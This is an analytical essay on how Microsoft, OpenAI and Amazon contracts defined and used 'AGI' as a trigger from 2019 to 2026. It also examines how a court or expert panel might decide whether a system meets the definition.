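OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders agreed that the foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", according to a January 2026 court order in *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants* (FindLaw, 2026). By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for building AGI. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn only a capped return, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, with a right to profits of up to $20 billion.

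The companies also signed a collaboration agreement. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and become OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In return, Microsoft got an exclusive license to sell one of the models for a year. OpenAI said publicly that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI thought that building a product instead would change its focus.

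A license for pre-AGI technology needs a way to tell when AGI begins. The 36-page contract from 2019, which became public as a trial exhibit in May 2026, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported. OpenAI's charter has almost the same wording but uses the plural "systems". On its face, the contract required a single system to meet a standard that several systems could meet together under the charter.

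OpenAI wrote that its nonprofit board "determines when we've attained AGI," in a statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. It also said AGI fell outside Microsoft's licenses and all other commercial terms. The statement defined AGI in the same words as the contract, so the exhibit mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already said in public. OpenAI did not mention any way Microsoft could challenge the board's decision.

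Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void. OpenAI's statement is narrower, excluding AGI without changing the terms for earlier technology. On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models but would have had no right to the new system. The difference might not have mattered for long, because customers move to better models quickly.

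For OpenAI, the clause protected its nonprofit purpose. The founders had promised that AGI would benefit everyone, and they could hardly keep that promise if an investor held a license to it. Microsoft knew that OpenAI's origins could conflict with a commercial deal. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans for a commercial venture. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft probably accepted the clause because AGI looked remote, while the license and the cloud business were immediate.

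In the 2019 contract, "AGI" seems to have been a term of approval for at least one party, because OpenAI used it to mark an achievement it considered too important for any investor to own. This counts against the doubt, raised in the last section, that the word expresses approval in a payment clause.

### 2023: "sufficient AGI"

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021, with its returns capped at $12 billion. In January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest $10 billion more, with returns capped at $60 billion and the cap rising by 20% a year from January 2025. This brought its total commitment to $13 billion, although OpenAI's board could declare some of the technology off limits to Microsoft.

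The companies amended their agreement when Microsoft invested in 2023. According to press reports, they added the concept of "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare only with Microsoft's approval. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion (Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the report). The Decoder's summary, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older test of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

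If the summaries are accurate, "only when" makes the $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one. Willison therefore goes too far in asking whether AGI had become whatever could make that much. A program that earned $100 billion by trading shares but could do nothing else would have failed the older test, and a system that outperformed people at most jobs would have failed the new one if it could never earn that much.

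The court order helps to explain the size of the figure. Microsoft's three caps of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to $92 billion, the return Microsoft was aiming for in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The other early investors could presumably claim the remaining few billion. If so, the threshold was the point at which OpenAI's technology could pay off its early investors in full. The finance columnist Matt Levine imagined something similar in a 2023 story, quoted by Willison, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says goodbye to them.

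Applying the threshold would have required a lot of judgment, even though it was a sum of money. The test was whether systems could generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast earnings and choose the period over which to count them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, according to The Decoder.

The threshold also may not have stayed at $100 billion. If it followed Microsoft's caps, the yearly 20% increase would have raised Microsoft's part from $92 billion to about $118 billion by January 2026 and, with compounding, to about $211 billion by 2030. An OpenAI witness, cited in the court order, said the original for-profit partnership's profit cap was "north of $250 billion". Anyone applying the test would first have had to decide which maximum counted.

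The approval requirement probably mattered more to Microsoft than the profit threshold did. Under the 2019 terms, the board's view prevailed if the companies disagreed about AGI, but under the new terms a declaration would fail without Microsoft's approval. If "sufficient AGI" governed only some of Microsoft's rights, the board kept its original power over the others. But the report that AGI would be achieved "only when" the profits were in reach suggests that the new test governed all of Microsoft's rights and gave it a veto. In return, OpenAI got $10 billion and more supercomputers.

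### October 2025: an expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues profit alongside a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the change in a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28. After the change, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion.

Under the new agreement OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The companies did not publish the names of any panel members, say who would choose them or describe the criteria. They did publish the dates and events on which Microsoft's main rights would end:

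| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property | At AGI |
| Exclusivity for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in giving developers access to the models | At AGI |
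| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |

The term in the first row reversed the 2019 bargain by extending Microsoft's license to models made after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration of AGI could therefore no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology it was selling. The research rights in the second row covered both the methods OpenAI used to develop its systems and the models meant only for research or internal use. They did not cover model weights, architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these whatever the panel found.

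AGI still mattered a great deal to both companies, since a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's revenue share and its access to OpenAI's methods. Microsoft would have lost nearly everything that depended on AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and the panel's main job would have been to prevent a premature declaration.

The announcement describes the triggering event in three different ways. Microsoft's exclusivity was to last until AGI, and the revenue share until the panel verified AGI. A third provision referred to AGI "being declared". It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the scale of the leading systems of the time. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January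 and the panel had agreed in December, Microsoft's exclusivity might have ended in either month, or on an earlier day when the system first met the definition. The public summary doesn't settle which date would apply, though the signed agreement may well do so.

Both companies gained something from the October terms. For Microsoft, outsiders instead of OpenAI's board would judge whether AGI had been reached, and its access to OpenAI's models was secured until 2032. OpenAI got Microsoft's support for the restructuring and permission to develop some products with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

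On February 27, 2026, the day Amazon announced its investment, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their partnership had not changed. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI had been achieved remained the same. Outsiders learned little from this because the October announcement had not given the definition, which could have been the charter's wording, the reported profit test, or both.

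### How the clause gave OpenAI leverage

OpenAI could benefit from the clause without having AGI or even claiming to have it. If the board had declared AGI under the early terms, Microsoft would have had to accept or contest the declaration. GeekWire notes that OpenAI's technology powers Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Bing search engine and Azure OpenAI Service. During a dispute, customers of these products would not have known whether they would get OpenAI's next model, so Microsoft could have lost business even if it eventually won.

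Microsoft should have been willing to pay to remove the risk of an AGI declaration. To use invented figures, if a declaration put $100 billion of future business in doubt and Microsoft thought it had a 5% chance of losing the argument, removing the clause would be worth about $5 billion to it, plus the cost of the dispute. If the contract had set a clear test that OpenAI was nowhere near passing, that chance would have been close to zero and Microsoft would have had little reason to pay. The uncertain meaning of "AGI" was therefore worth money to OpenAI. Its value would have grown as the models improved, since a declaration that sounded absurd in 2019 would have been easier to defend in 2026.

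Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI. At the Musk trial, a witness named Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, GeekWire reported. He added that Microsoft had never refused a request. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's computers, and a declaration of AGI that most experts rejected would have hurt its reputation with other potential funders.

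The AGI clause very probably gave OpenAI some leverage, but the public evidence can't show how much of either deal it explains. The published terms don't show whether OpenAI ever threatened to declare AGI. In October 2025 Microsoft gained protection against a declaration and OpenAI gained freedom to work with other companies, which is consistent with a trade. But the terms would look the same if the companies had mainly been negotiating Microsoft's consent to the restructuring and the AGI terms had been secondary.

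The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the agreement's opacity and the sums involved made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable". The companies avoided one by changing the contract again.

### April 2026: dates instead of AGI

On April 27, 2026, as the Musk trial was beginning, Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms in which AGI no longer had a visible role. Microsoft's license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but subject to a total cap. The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI could now offer its products on any cloud, and Amazon quickly moved to carry its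 models.

Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and he found that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The phrase covers only OpenAI's payments, but the other terms also support his reading. Exclusivity, which had been due to end at AGI, had now ended for everyone, and the license to models and products already ran to a fixed date.

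It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's access to the research methods, which was to last until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI. The terms that Willison quotes do not mention the methods, and the companies did not say what became of the panel. But GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models, and Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. On the whole it is safe to treat the clause as gone, though the evidence is much stronger for the payments and the main license than for the research rights.

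The reasons can again only be inferred. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but a declaration of AGI could no longer cut its revenue short. OpenAI lost the chance to end the payments early but gained a cap on their total and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. A company considering a stock market listing would also find capped payments with an end date much easier to explain to investors than payments that depend on a panel's view of AGI. Altman had said in February that OpenAI was open to going public "at the right time".

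The new terms are rules, and they have the usual defect of applying regardless of their purpose. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that everyone accepts as AGI, Microsoft will have a license to it for another five years, and the license will have expired by 2033 even if nobody has built one. The published terms no longer include the 2019 clause's aim of keeping AGI out of an investor's hands.

The change also suggests that, by 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each cared mainly about access and revenue, which they could divide without deciding what AGI is. People committed to rival conceptions of justice or democracy do not normally settle their disputes by picking a year. The companies' willingness to do so fits Pennanen's view that contestedness depends on the setting, which here had changed within a single partnership. OpenAI's original reason for the clause concerned who should control a technology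 it expected to transform the world, and a date could not have served that purpose.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The first $15 billion was due on March 31. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, describes the conditions for the other $35 billion. Amazon would have to pay it when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could also choose to pay earlier.

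Amazon filed the signed letter with the notice. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) sets out three ways in which it could come to buy the remaining shares:

- Before a listing, Amazon could buy some or all of them whenever it liked. The purchase would normally take place on the sixth business day after Amazon gave notice.
- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred before a listing, OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon. Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving the notice.
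- If OpenAI gave notice of a planned listing, Amazon had to buy them four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement if that was later.

Amazon redacted the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event, leaving only three asterisks in square brackets. According to a note at the top of the letter, Amazon left out passages that it considers private and "not material". It also redacted the definition of a "Specified Event", which could postpone the purchase, and some conditions about the companies' commercial agreements. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' separate collaboration agreement ended.

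Press reports described the hidden event as an AGI milestone. GeekWire reported this only as speculation by The Verge and others, and cited a remark Altman had made to CNBC as a sign that they were wrong: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But the remark doesn't rule out an AGI milestone. Altman was talking about deals in which reaching AGI stops something, as it would have under the Microsoft agreement. An AGI milestone in the Amazon agreement would start a payment instead.

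The public parts of the filing give weak evidence both for and against an AGI milestone. The notice to the SEC uses the plural "milestones", so AGI could be one of several, or not among them at all. The timetable counts somewhat against a test based on AGI alone, because five business days is hardly enough to check whether a machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and the visible text doesn't mention an expert panel. The hidden definition may include its own verification procedure, or the event may be something simpler, such as a revenue figure. If Amazon disputed that the event had happened, Delaware's Chancery Court would hear the case without a jury. The companies also agreed that a court should not interpret unclear wording against the company that drafted it.

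If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had two financial reasons to declare it in the spring of 2026. During the two months between the Amazon deal and the new Microsoft terms, a declaration could have brought in $35 billion from Amazon and, once the panel had verified it, ended the revenue payments to Microsoft. But the two contracts may have defined AGI differently. OpenAI might have met Amazon's definition but not Microsoft's, and would then have had to explain the discrepancy in public.

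An AGI milestone would still have been much less dangerous for Amazon than the 2019 clause was for Microsoft, because Amazon would get shares for its money. The letter fixed the price, which works out to about $688 a share. A real breakthrough would probably make the shares worth more than that, so Amazon would be glad to buy them even without a milestone. It would have reason to dispute a declaration of AGI mainly if the shares were worth less than $688, which would mean that other investors also doubted the breakthrough. The stakes are lower still because OpenAI could get the same money by going public, without making any claim about AGI.

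Some of the money would also come back to Amazon. According to Amazon, as part of the partnership OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years and committed to using about two gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. This gave Amazon a reason to want OpenAI well funded whether or not OpenAI had met any milestone.

Payment of the $35 billion is poor evidence that OpenAI has reached AGI or any other milestone. Amazon could pay because a Mandatory Funding Event had occurred or because OpenAI was about to list. It could also choose to buy because the shares had become a bargain at the February price, without waiting for anything to happen at OpenAI. The sender of the notice before the purchase would narrow down the reason, since Amazon sends it for a voluntary purchase and OpenAI sends it for a listing or a Mandatory Funding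 Event.

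## How a court would decide whether AGI had been reached

In his *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI, Elon Musk asked the San Francisco Superior Court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and therefore falls outside Microsoft's license. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system, and on other models in development.

Musk relied on Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Their statement is weaker evidence than he suggested, since an incomplete AGI may not be AGI. He also argued that OpenAI's board could not be trusted with the decision because, under Microsoft's influence, it would put off the finding forever, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*.

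Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reproduces his new request that the court declare the license void or, if it was valid, declare that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and other next-generation models were AGI. One difficulty was that Musk was not a party to the license, and courts normally enforce a contract only for the parties and people the parties meant to benefit.

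No court has decided whether AGI has been reached. In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract with him, because she did not accept that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed one. She let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) reported. By the trial in spring 2026, the main issue was whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information. On May 18 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and she adopted its verdict, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

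If the case had gone further, the two sides would have started from different definitions of AGI. Musk's amended federal complaint described it as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". In its answer, OpenAI (2025) rejected this description and defined AGI as systems that are smarter than humans in general and also "can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 arguably met Musk's definition but fell far short of OpenAI's.

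### A suit by Microsoft

As a party to the license, Microsoft would have had no trouble getting a judge to interpret it. Suppose the 2019 terms had still applied in September 2026, and OpenAI's board had declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI and refused to license it. Microsoft could have sued, asking the court to declare that Astra was still pre-AGI technology and to order OpenAI to provide it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a clause under which Microsoft would have kept the existing models but risked losing later ones, so the dispute would have been over Astra and its successors.

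The judge would have the 2019 definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's statement that its board determines when the company has reached AGI. State law governs most contracts and varies in detail, but American courts often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it to summarize the common law. It is not itself law, but judges have adopted much of it.

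### Is the term too indefinite to enforce?

Microsoft might first argue that a clause about AGI is unenforceable. Section 33 of the *Restatement*, reprinted in Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law* (2017), requires the terms of a contract to be reasonably certain. They are certain enough if they give a court "a basis for determining the existence of a breach" and for choosing a remedy. Open terms can also be a sign that the parties had not finished bargaining.

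A lawyer could draw on Gallie to argue that if reasonable people will always disagree about what AGI requires, a judge has no neutral basis for finding a breach, and any ruling would take a side. A New York court raised a similar concern in a 1981 decision excerpted in Open Casebook's *Indefiniteness*. It warned that a court that enforced an uncertain promise would impose "its own conception of what the parties should or might have undertaken".

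But the lease in the New York case left a term open. It let the tenant renew at a rent "to be agreed upon", and the parties never agreed. Courts sometimes enforce even open terms. In *U St. Music Hall v. JRC* (2022), the D.C. Court of Appeals enforced a tenant's option to renew by reading "annual base rent" as a reasonable rent, and it adopted a rule that upholds options whose price the parties leave for later. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* describes an English case with the opposite result. The seller of a business was to earn further payments for four years and for "such further period as shall reasonably be agreed". The Court of Appeal held the extension void because the contract gave no objective measure of its length.

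Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on the words of a definition in 2019, so they left no such blank, but they would have difficulty applying it. Courts regularly apply words that the parties disagree about by the time they sue, such as "reasonable", "satisfactory" and "good faith". According to an entry from the legal encyclopedia *Am Jur 2d* on FindLaw, a term is also definite enough if it is capable of "being reduced to certainty". Economists and engineers could give a judge a good deal of evidence on how Astra compares with human workers. The remedy would be straightforward, because the license either covers Astra or doesn't.

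This argument would also be risky for Microsoft, because the license covered "pre-AGI" technology and the disputed term therefore defined the license's scope. If the judge struck out only the limit, Microsoft would have a license to everything OpenAI ever built, but if the judge found the whole grant too uncertain, it would have no license at all. A judge would be very reluctant to do either after the companies had exchanged billions of dollars under the agreement over seven years. Under Section 34 of the *Restatement*, performance can remove initial uncertainty.

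A contested concept therefore does not usually make a clause void. The argument that it does is most plausible when a contract promises payment "when AGI is achieved" without defining AGI or saying who decides, and neither side has begun to perform. Even then, a judge could reject a claim for payment based on a chess program. Gallie denied that anyone could find a general principle for ranking rival uses of a contested word, but a judge can decide without one which party has the better case about one system under one contract. Lawyers will find it hard to predict who will win, and the loser may remain unpersuaded, but neither problem makes a contract unenforceable.

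### Whose meaning prevails?

If the clause is enforceable, the judge has to interpret it. Under section 201 of the *Restatement*, if both parties meant the same thing when they signed, that meaning governs, even if it is unusual. If they meant different things, the court asks what each knew or had reason to know. Suppose OpenAI took "AGI" to mean superhuman performance in every profession and did not know that Microsoft understood it differently. If Microsoft knew OpenAI's meaning, that meaning would prevail. It would also prevail if Microsoft merely had reason to know it, provided that OpenAI had no reason to know Microsoft's meaning. If neither party's meaning prevails under these rules, neither is bound by the other's, and they may have no agreement on the point.

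The standard legal example of people signing the same words without agreeing is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing from there, one in October and one in December. The buyer said he had meant the October ship, but the seller had sent the cotton on the December one. The court ruled for the buyer without explaining why.

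A dispute over whether AGI had been reached is unlikely to resemble *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, in which each merchant had a different ship named *Peerless* in mind. There is no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI were each thinking of a definite and different machine. They shared a definition and probably never asked how it would apply in a close case.

A closer comparison is *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), in which Judge Henry Friendly, sitting in a federal court in New York, had to decide what "chicken" meant in a sales contract. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes. The American seller shipped stewing hens, which are old and tough, for the larger size, and the buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying.

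Friendly thought the word was ambiguous and looked for evidence of how the parties had used it. They had exchanged cables mostly in German but had used the English word "chicken". Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed about its meaning, and the seller was new to the trade anyway. Department of Agriculture regulations counted stewing hens as chickens. The price supported the seller's reading, because young birds of the larger size cost more on the market than the buyer had agreed to pay, and the buyer can't have expected the seller to take a loss on purpose. Friendly decided the case without settling what "chicken" means, because the buyer had to prove that the contract used the word in the narrow sense and had not done so.

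A judge in the Microsoft case could look for the same kinds of evidence:

- **Drafts and emails from 2019.** These might show whether anyone discussed cost, physical labor or the meaning of "most". They would be the best evidence if they existed.
- **Usage in the field.** Researchers would disagree even more than the poultry dealers did, so this would probably help neither side. OpenAI's charter would be more useful, because OpenAI had published it before the deal and it has almost the same wording.
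- **Price.** Microsoft would argue that nobody invests $1 billion for a license that a modest improvement in chatbots could cut short. OpenAI could answer that the price was so low because the license excluded AGI.
- **Conduct.** OpenAI licensed GPT-4 to Microsoft without calling it AGI, which suggests that both companies set the bar above GPT-4.
- **Later statements.** Reuters quotes Altman as saying in late 2025 that "we built AGI", and reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would rather look for growth of 10 percent in the world economy. Neither remark is good evidence of what the companies meant in 2019.

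OpenAI's answer to Musk's lawsuit could weaken its position against Microsoft because it described AGI as systems that are smarter than humans *and* can outperform them at most valuable work, which is stricter than the 2019 definition. Microsoft would ask why OpenAI applies one test when excluding a system from a license and two when defending itself against Musk. The filing would not bind OpenAI in a different case, but it would be embarrassing.

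Section 201 works only if the parties attached some meaning to the disputed point. If nobody in 2019 thought about whether to count tasks or wages, the judge has no meaning to discover. CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, a textbook chapter, explains that every contract is incomplete and that courts routinely fill the gaps. Speidel, in *Restatement Second*, treats section 204 as the core of the *Restatement*'s method. Under that section, a court supplies a reasonable term where the parties have a contract but left out something essential. A judge who did this for AGI would openly choose a conception for the parties and give reasons for the choice.

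As in *Frigaliment*, the burden of proof might decide the case. OpenAI would argue that Microsoft has to prove Astra falls within a license for "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft would reply that OpenAI has to prove the exception it relies on. Because the term is contested, the evidence may well be close enough for the burden of proof to matter more than expert testimony about intelligence.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

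The definition has five parts that Microsoft and OpenAI could dispute.

The parties would dispute whether Astra is "a highly autonomous system." It can operate office software without help, but a company may still require a person to approve each payment Astra makes. OpenAI would argue that autonomy means what a system can do if people let it. Microsoft would argue that a system that needs a person's approval a hundred times a day is not highly autonomous, whatever the reason for the approvals. The judge would also have to decide whether a thousand copies of a model working together are one system.

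The definition doesn't say how to measure whether a system "outperforms" humans. Suppose a system drafts a better contract than a lawyer does but costs $2,000 to run, while the lawyer charges $800. The system outperforms the lawyer on quality but not on value for money. Reuters asks whether anyone can measure performance without deploying a system in the real world, and what happens if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. OpenAI's answer to Musk uses "can outperform", which suggests that laboratory tests might be enough. But the 2019 contract uses "outperforms", which Microsoft could read as requiring results from actual work.

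**"Humans."** The judge would have to decide which humans the system must outperform. A system may write better Portuguese than the average person but worse than the average translator. For paid work, it makes most sense to compare the system with people who do that work for a living, because an employer choosing a translator doesn't consider the average person. The judge would then have to choose between the typical professional and the best one, and decide which tools they may use. If accountants already work with AI, a new system has to outperform an accountant assisted by last year's AI, which gets harder every year.

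Paid work clearly counts as "economically valuable work." Unpaid care for a relative has economic value too, but it doesn't appear in payroll records. Nothing in the definition excludes physical work, so Microsoft could insist that plumbing and nursing count, which Astra can't physically do. The date also matters, because if AI makes bookkeeping almost free, employers will spend far less on it and it will shrink as a share of economically valuable work. A system could pass the test one year and fail it a few years later because it had made the work it does so cheap. A fixed base year, such as the year of signing, would avoid this.

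**"Most"** naturally means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. The table shows an invented economy in which a system does two of the four kinds of work better than people do.

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages | Does the system outperform humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work and customer support | 35% | 36% | 25% | Yes |
| Software and data analysis | 20% | 16% | 20% | Yes |
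| Management, law and medicine | 20% | 18% | 30% | No |
| Care, building and repair | 25% | 30% | 25% | No |
| **Total where the system outperforms humans** | **55%** | **52%** | **45%** | |

The system is AGI if the judge counts tasks or hours, but not if the judge counts wages. The parties could agree on every figure in the table and still go to court over which measure to use.

Both sides could also adjust the figures without changing the unit. Suppose the economy has 100 tasks, 35 of them clerical. If a statistician merged the clerical tasks into 20 broader ones, the system would outperform humans at 40 of 85 tasks, or 47%, and would fail. Leaving out care, building and repair would help OpenAI instead. The system would then outperform humans at work earning 45 of the remaining 75 points of wages, or 60%, and would pass even on Microsoft's preferred measure.

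Microsoft's argument for counting wages is the stronger one, because the definition refers to *economically valuable* work and a heart operation is worth more than an hour of filing. OpenAI could reply that "economically valuable" only excludes work nobody would pay for, such as hobbies, and that the court should then count the remaining work. Counting hours fits that reading well. Counting tasks is hardest to defend, because the number of tasks depends so heavily on who draws up the list.

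Astra's published results would not settle any of this. It completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, but that score doesn't measure the share of work at which it outperforms people. On this evidence, OpenAI would have great difficulty proving that Astra met the definition, and Microsoft would have some difficulty proving that it didn't.

### The board's discretion

OpenAI could avoid much of this argument if the contract made the board's determination conclusive. The judge would then have to decide only whether the board had used its power properly, not whether Astra is AGI. TechRepublic describes the board's authority as "sole". But when Musk alleged that the license gave this decision to the board, OpenAI admitted only that it had licensed pre-AGI technology in January 2023 and denied the rest of the paragraph containing the allegation. Because that denial covers several allegations,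 it doesn't show which of them OpenAI disputed.

Even a party with sole authority usually has to use it honestly. Section 205 of the *Restatement* imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing, which courts also call the implied covenant, on everyone who performs or enforces a contract. Judges apply the covenant narrowly in Delaware, where OpenAI registered its main companies. They use it to fill gaps, especially where a contract gives one party discretion without saying how to use it, but not to override the contract's words.

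*Glaxo Group v. DRIT*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2021, shows how narrow that role can be. Glaxo owed royalties on a drug for as long as certain patent rights lasted. Glaxo then ended those rights itself and stopped paying. A jury found that this violated the implied covenant, but the Supreme Court reversed because the agreement left no gap for the covenant to fill. The company receiving the royalties could have bargained for a promise that Glaxo would keep the patent in force, but had not.

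OpenAI would rely heavily on this case to argue that Microsoft can hardly complain about the board's interest, because it signed a contract that let an interested board make the decision. Microsoft would answer that Glaxo's right to surrender a patent didn't depend on any fact about the world, whereas OpenAI's board has to apply a definition. Microsoft would add that a determination that Astra meets that definition could be dishonest or absurd.

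The most likely result is a compromise between these positions. The judge would give the board some latitude on questions the definition leaves open, such as whether to count hours or wages, but would reject a determination that no reasonable board could have reached. Microsoft could also win by proving that the board did not believe its own finding, or that it chose its test after seeing which one Astra would pass. Microsoft's lawyers would quote Altman's "irrelevant marketing term" and Brockman's "spiritual concept", and the board would struggle to explain why it had ended a partner's rights because of an event that its own executives described this way.

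Musk worried about the opposite abuse, that the board would never declare AGI. The duty of good faith protects less well against delay, because Microsoft would have had no reason to sue over it and the public was not a party to the license. Musk brought a claim against OpenAI under the implied covenant of good faith, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. The board's financial interest also changed with the terms. By early 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, and verified AGI would have largely ended those payments.

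### What an expert panel can settle

In October 2025 the companies gave the final decision to an independent panel of experts instead. The effect of such a panel's decision depends first on whether the panel acts as an arbitrator or as an expert.

Arbitrators act as private judges. They hear evidence and argument from both sides, decide questions of law as well as fact, and make an award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set the award aside only for a few reasons, such as fraud, bias or a decision on something the parties never submitted, and an ordinary mistake of law isn't one of them. In an expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to answer a specified question, usually a factual one. The expert may investigate independently and need not hold a hearing. Buyers and sellers of companies often use accountants in this way to set the final price.

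Delaware's Court of Chancery set out the limits of an expert's authority in *Penton Business Media v. Informa* in 2018, and the state's Supreme Court endorsed its approach in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma* in 2023. If the contract makes an expert's answer final, the courts will not redo the expert's work just because they would have reached a different answer, but they check that the expert answered the question in the contract and acted honestly. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the courts also decide what the contract means. In *ArchKey v. Mona*, also in 2023, the Court of Chancery interpreted the disputed terms itself and left the accounting to the accountant.

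An earlier case shows that a court may refuse to send a dispute to an expert when it goes beyond the task the parties gave the expert. Westinghouse took over a nuclear construction business from Chicago Bridge & Iron in 2015, then used a price-adjustment clause to claim more than $2 billion, much of it because the business's past accounts had allegedly broken accounting rules. Westinghouse wanted an independent auditor to decide the matter. The Delaware Supreme Court refused in 2017, holding that the parties had hired the auditor only to account for changes between signing and closing.

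The public terms of the OpenAI panel required it only to "verify" a declaration of AGI. Suppose five experts had to verify a declaration about the system in the table. They agree about what the system can do, but three count tasks and find that it is AGI, while two count wages and find that it isn't. Microsoft could then argue in court that the choice between tasks and wages is a question about the meaning of the contract, which the companies never asked the panel to decide. After *ArchKey*, that argument would have a good chance of succeeding. If it did, the judge would decide whether to count tasks or wages and the panel would apply that decision, so the parties would need a court as well as the panel they had paid for.

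The companies could prevent this by stating the test in the panel's instructions, which would need to name the unit, the comparison group, the allowed cost and the base year. The experts would then have a factual question they could answer well. Or the companies could give the panel final authority over the meaning of AGI as well. A court would then probably let the three-to-two vote stand, but the result would depend on who chose the fifth member. The instructions should also define "verify", because a panel might check only whether the board had reasonable grounds for its declaration, or it might decide the whole question again.

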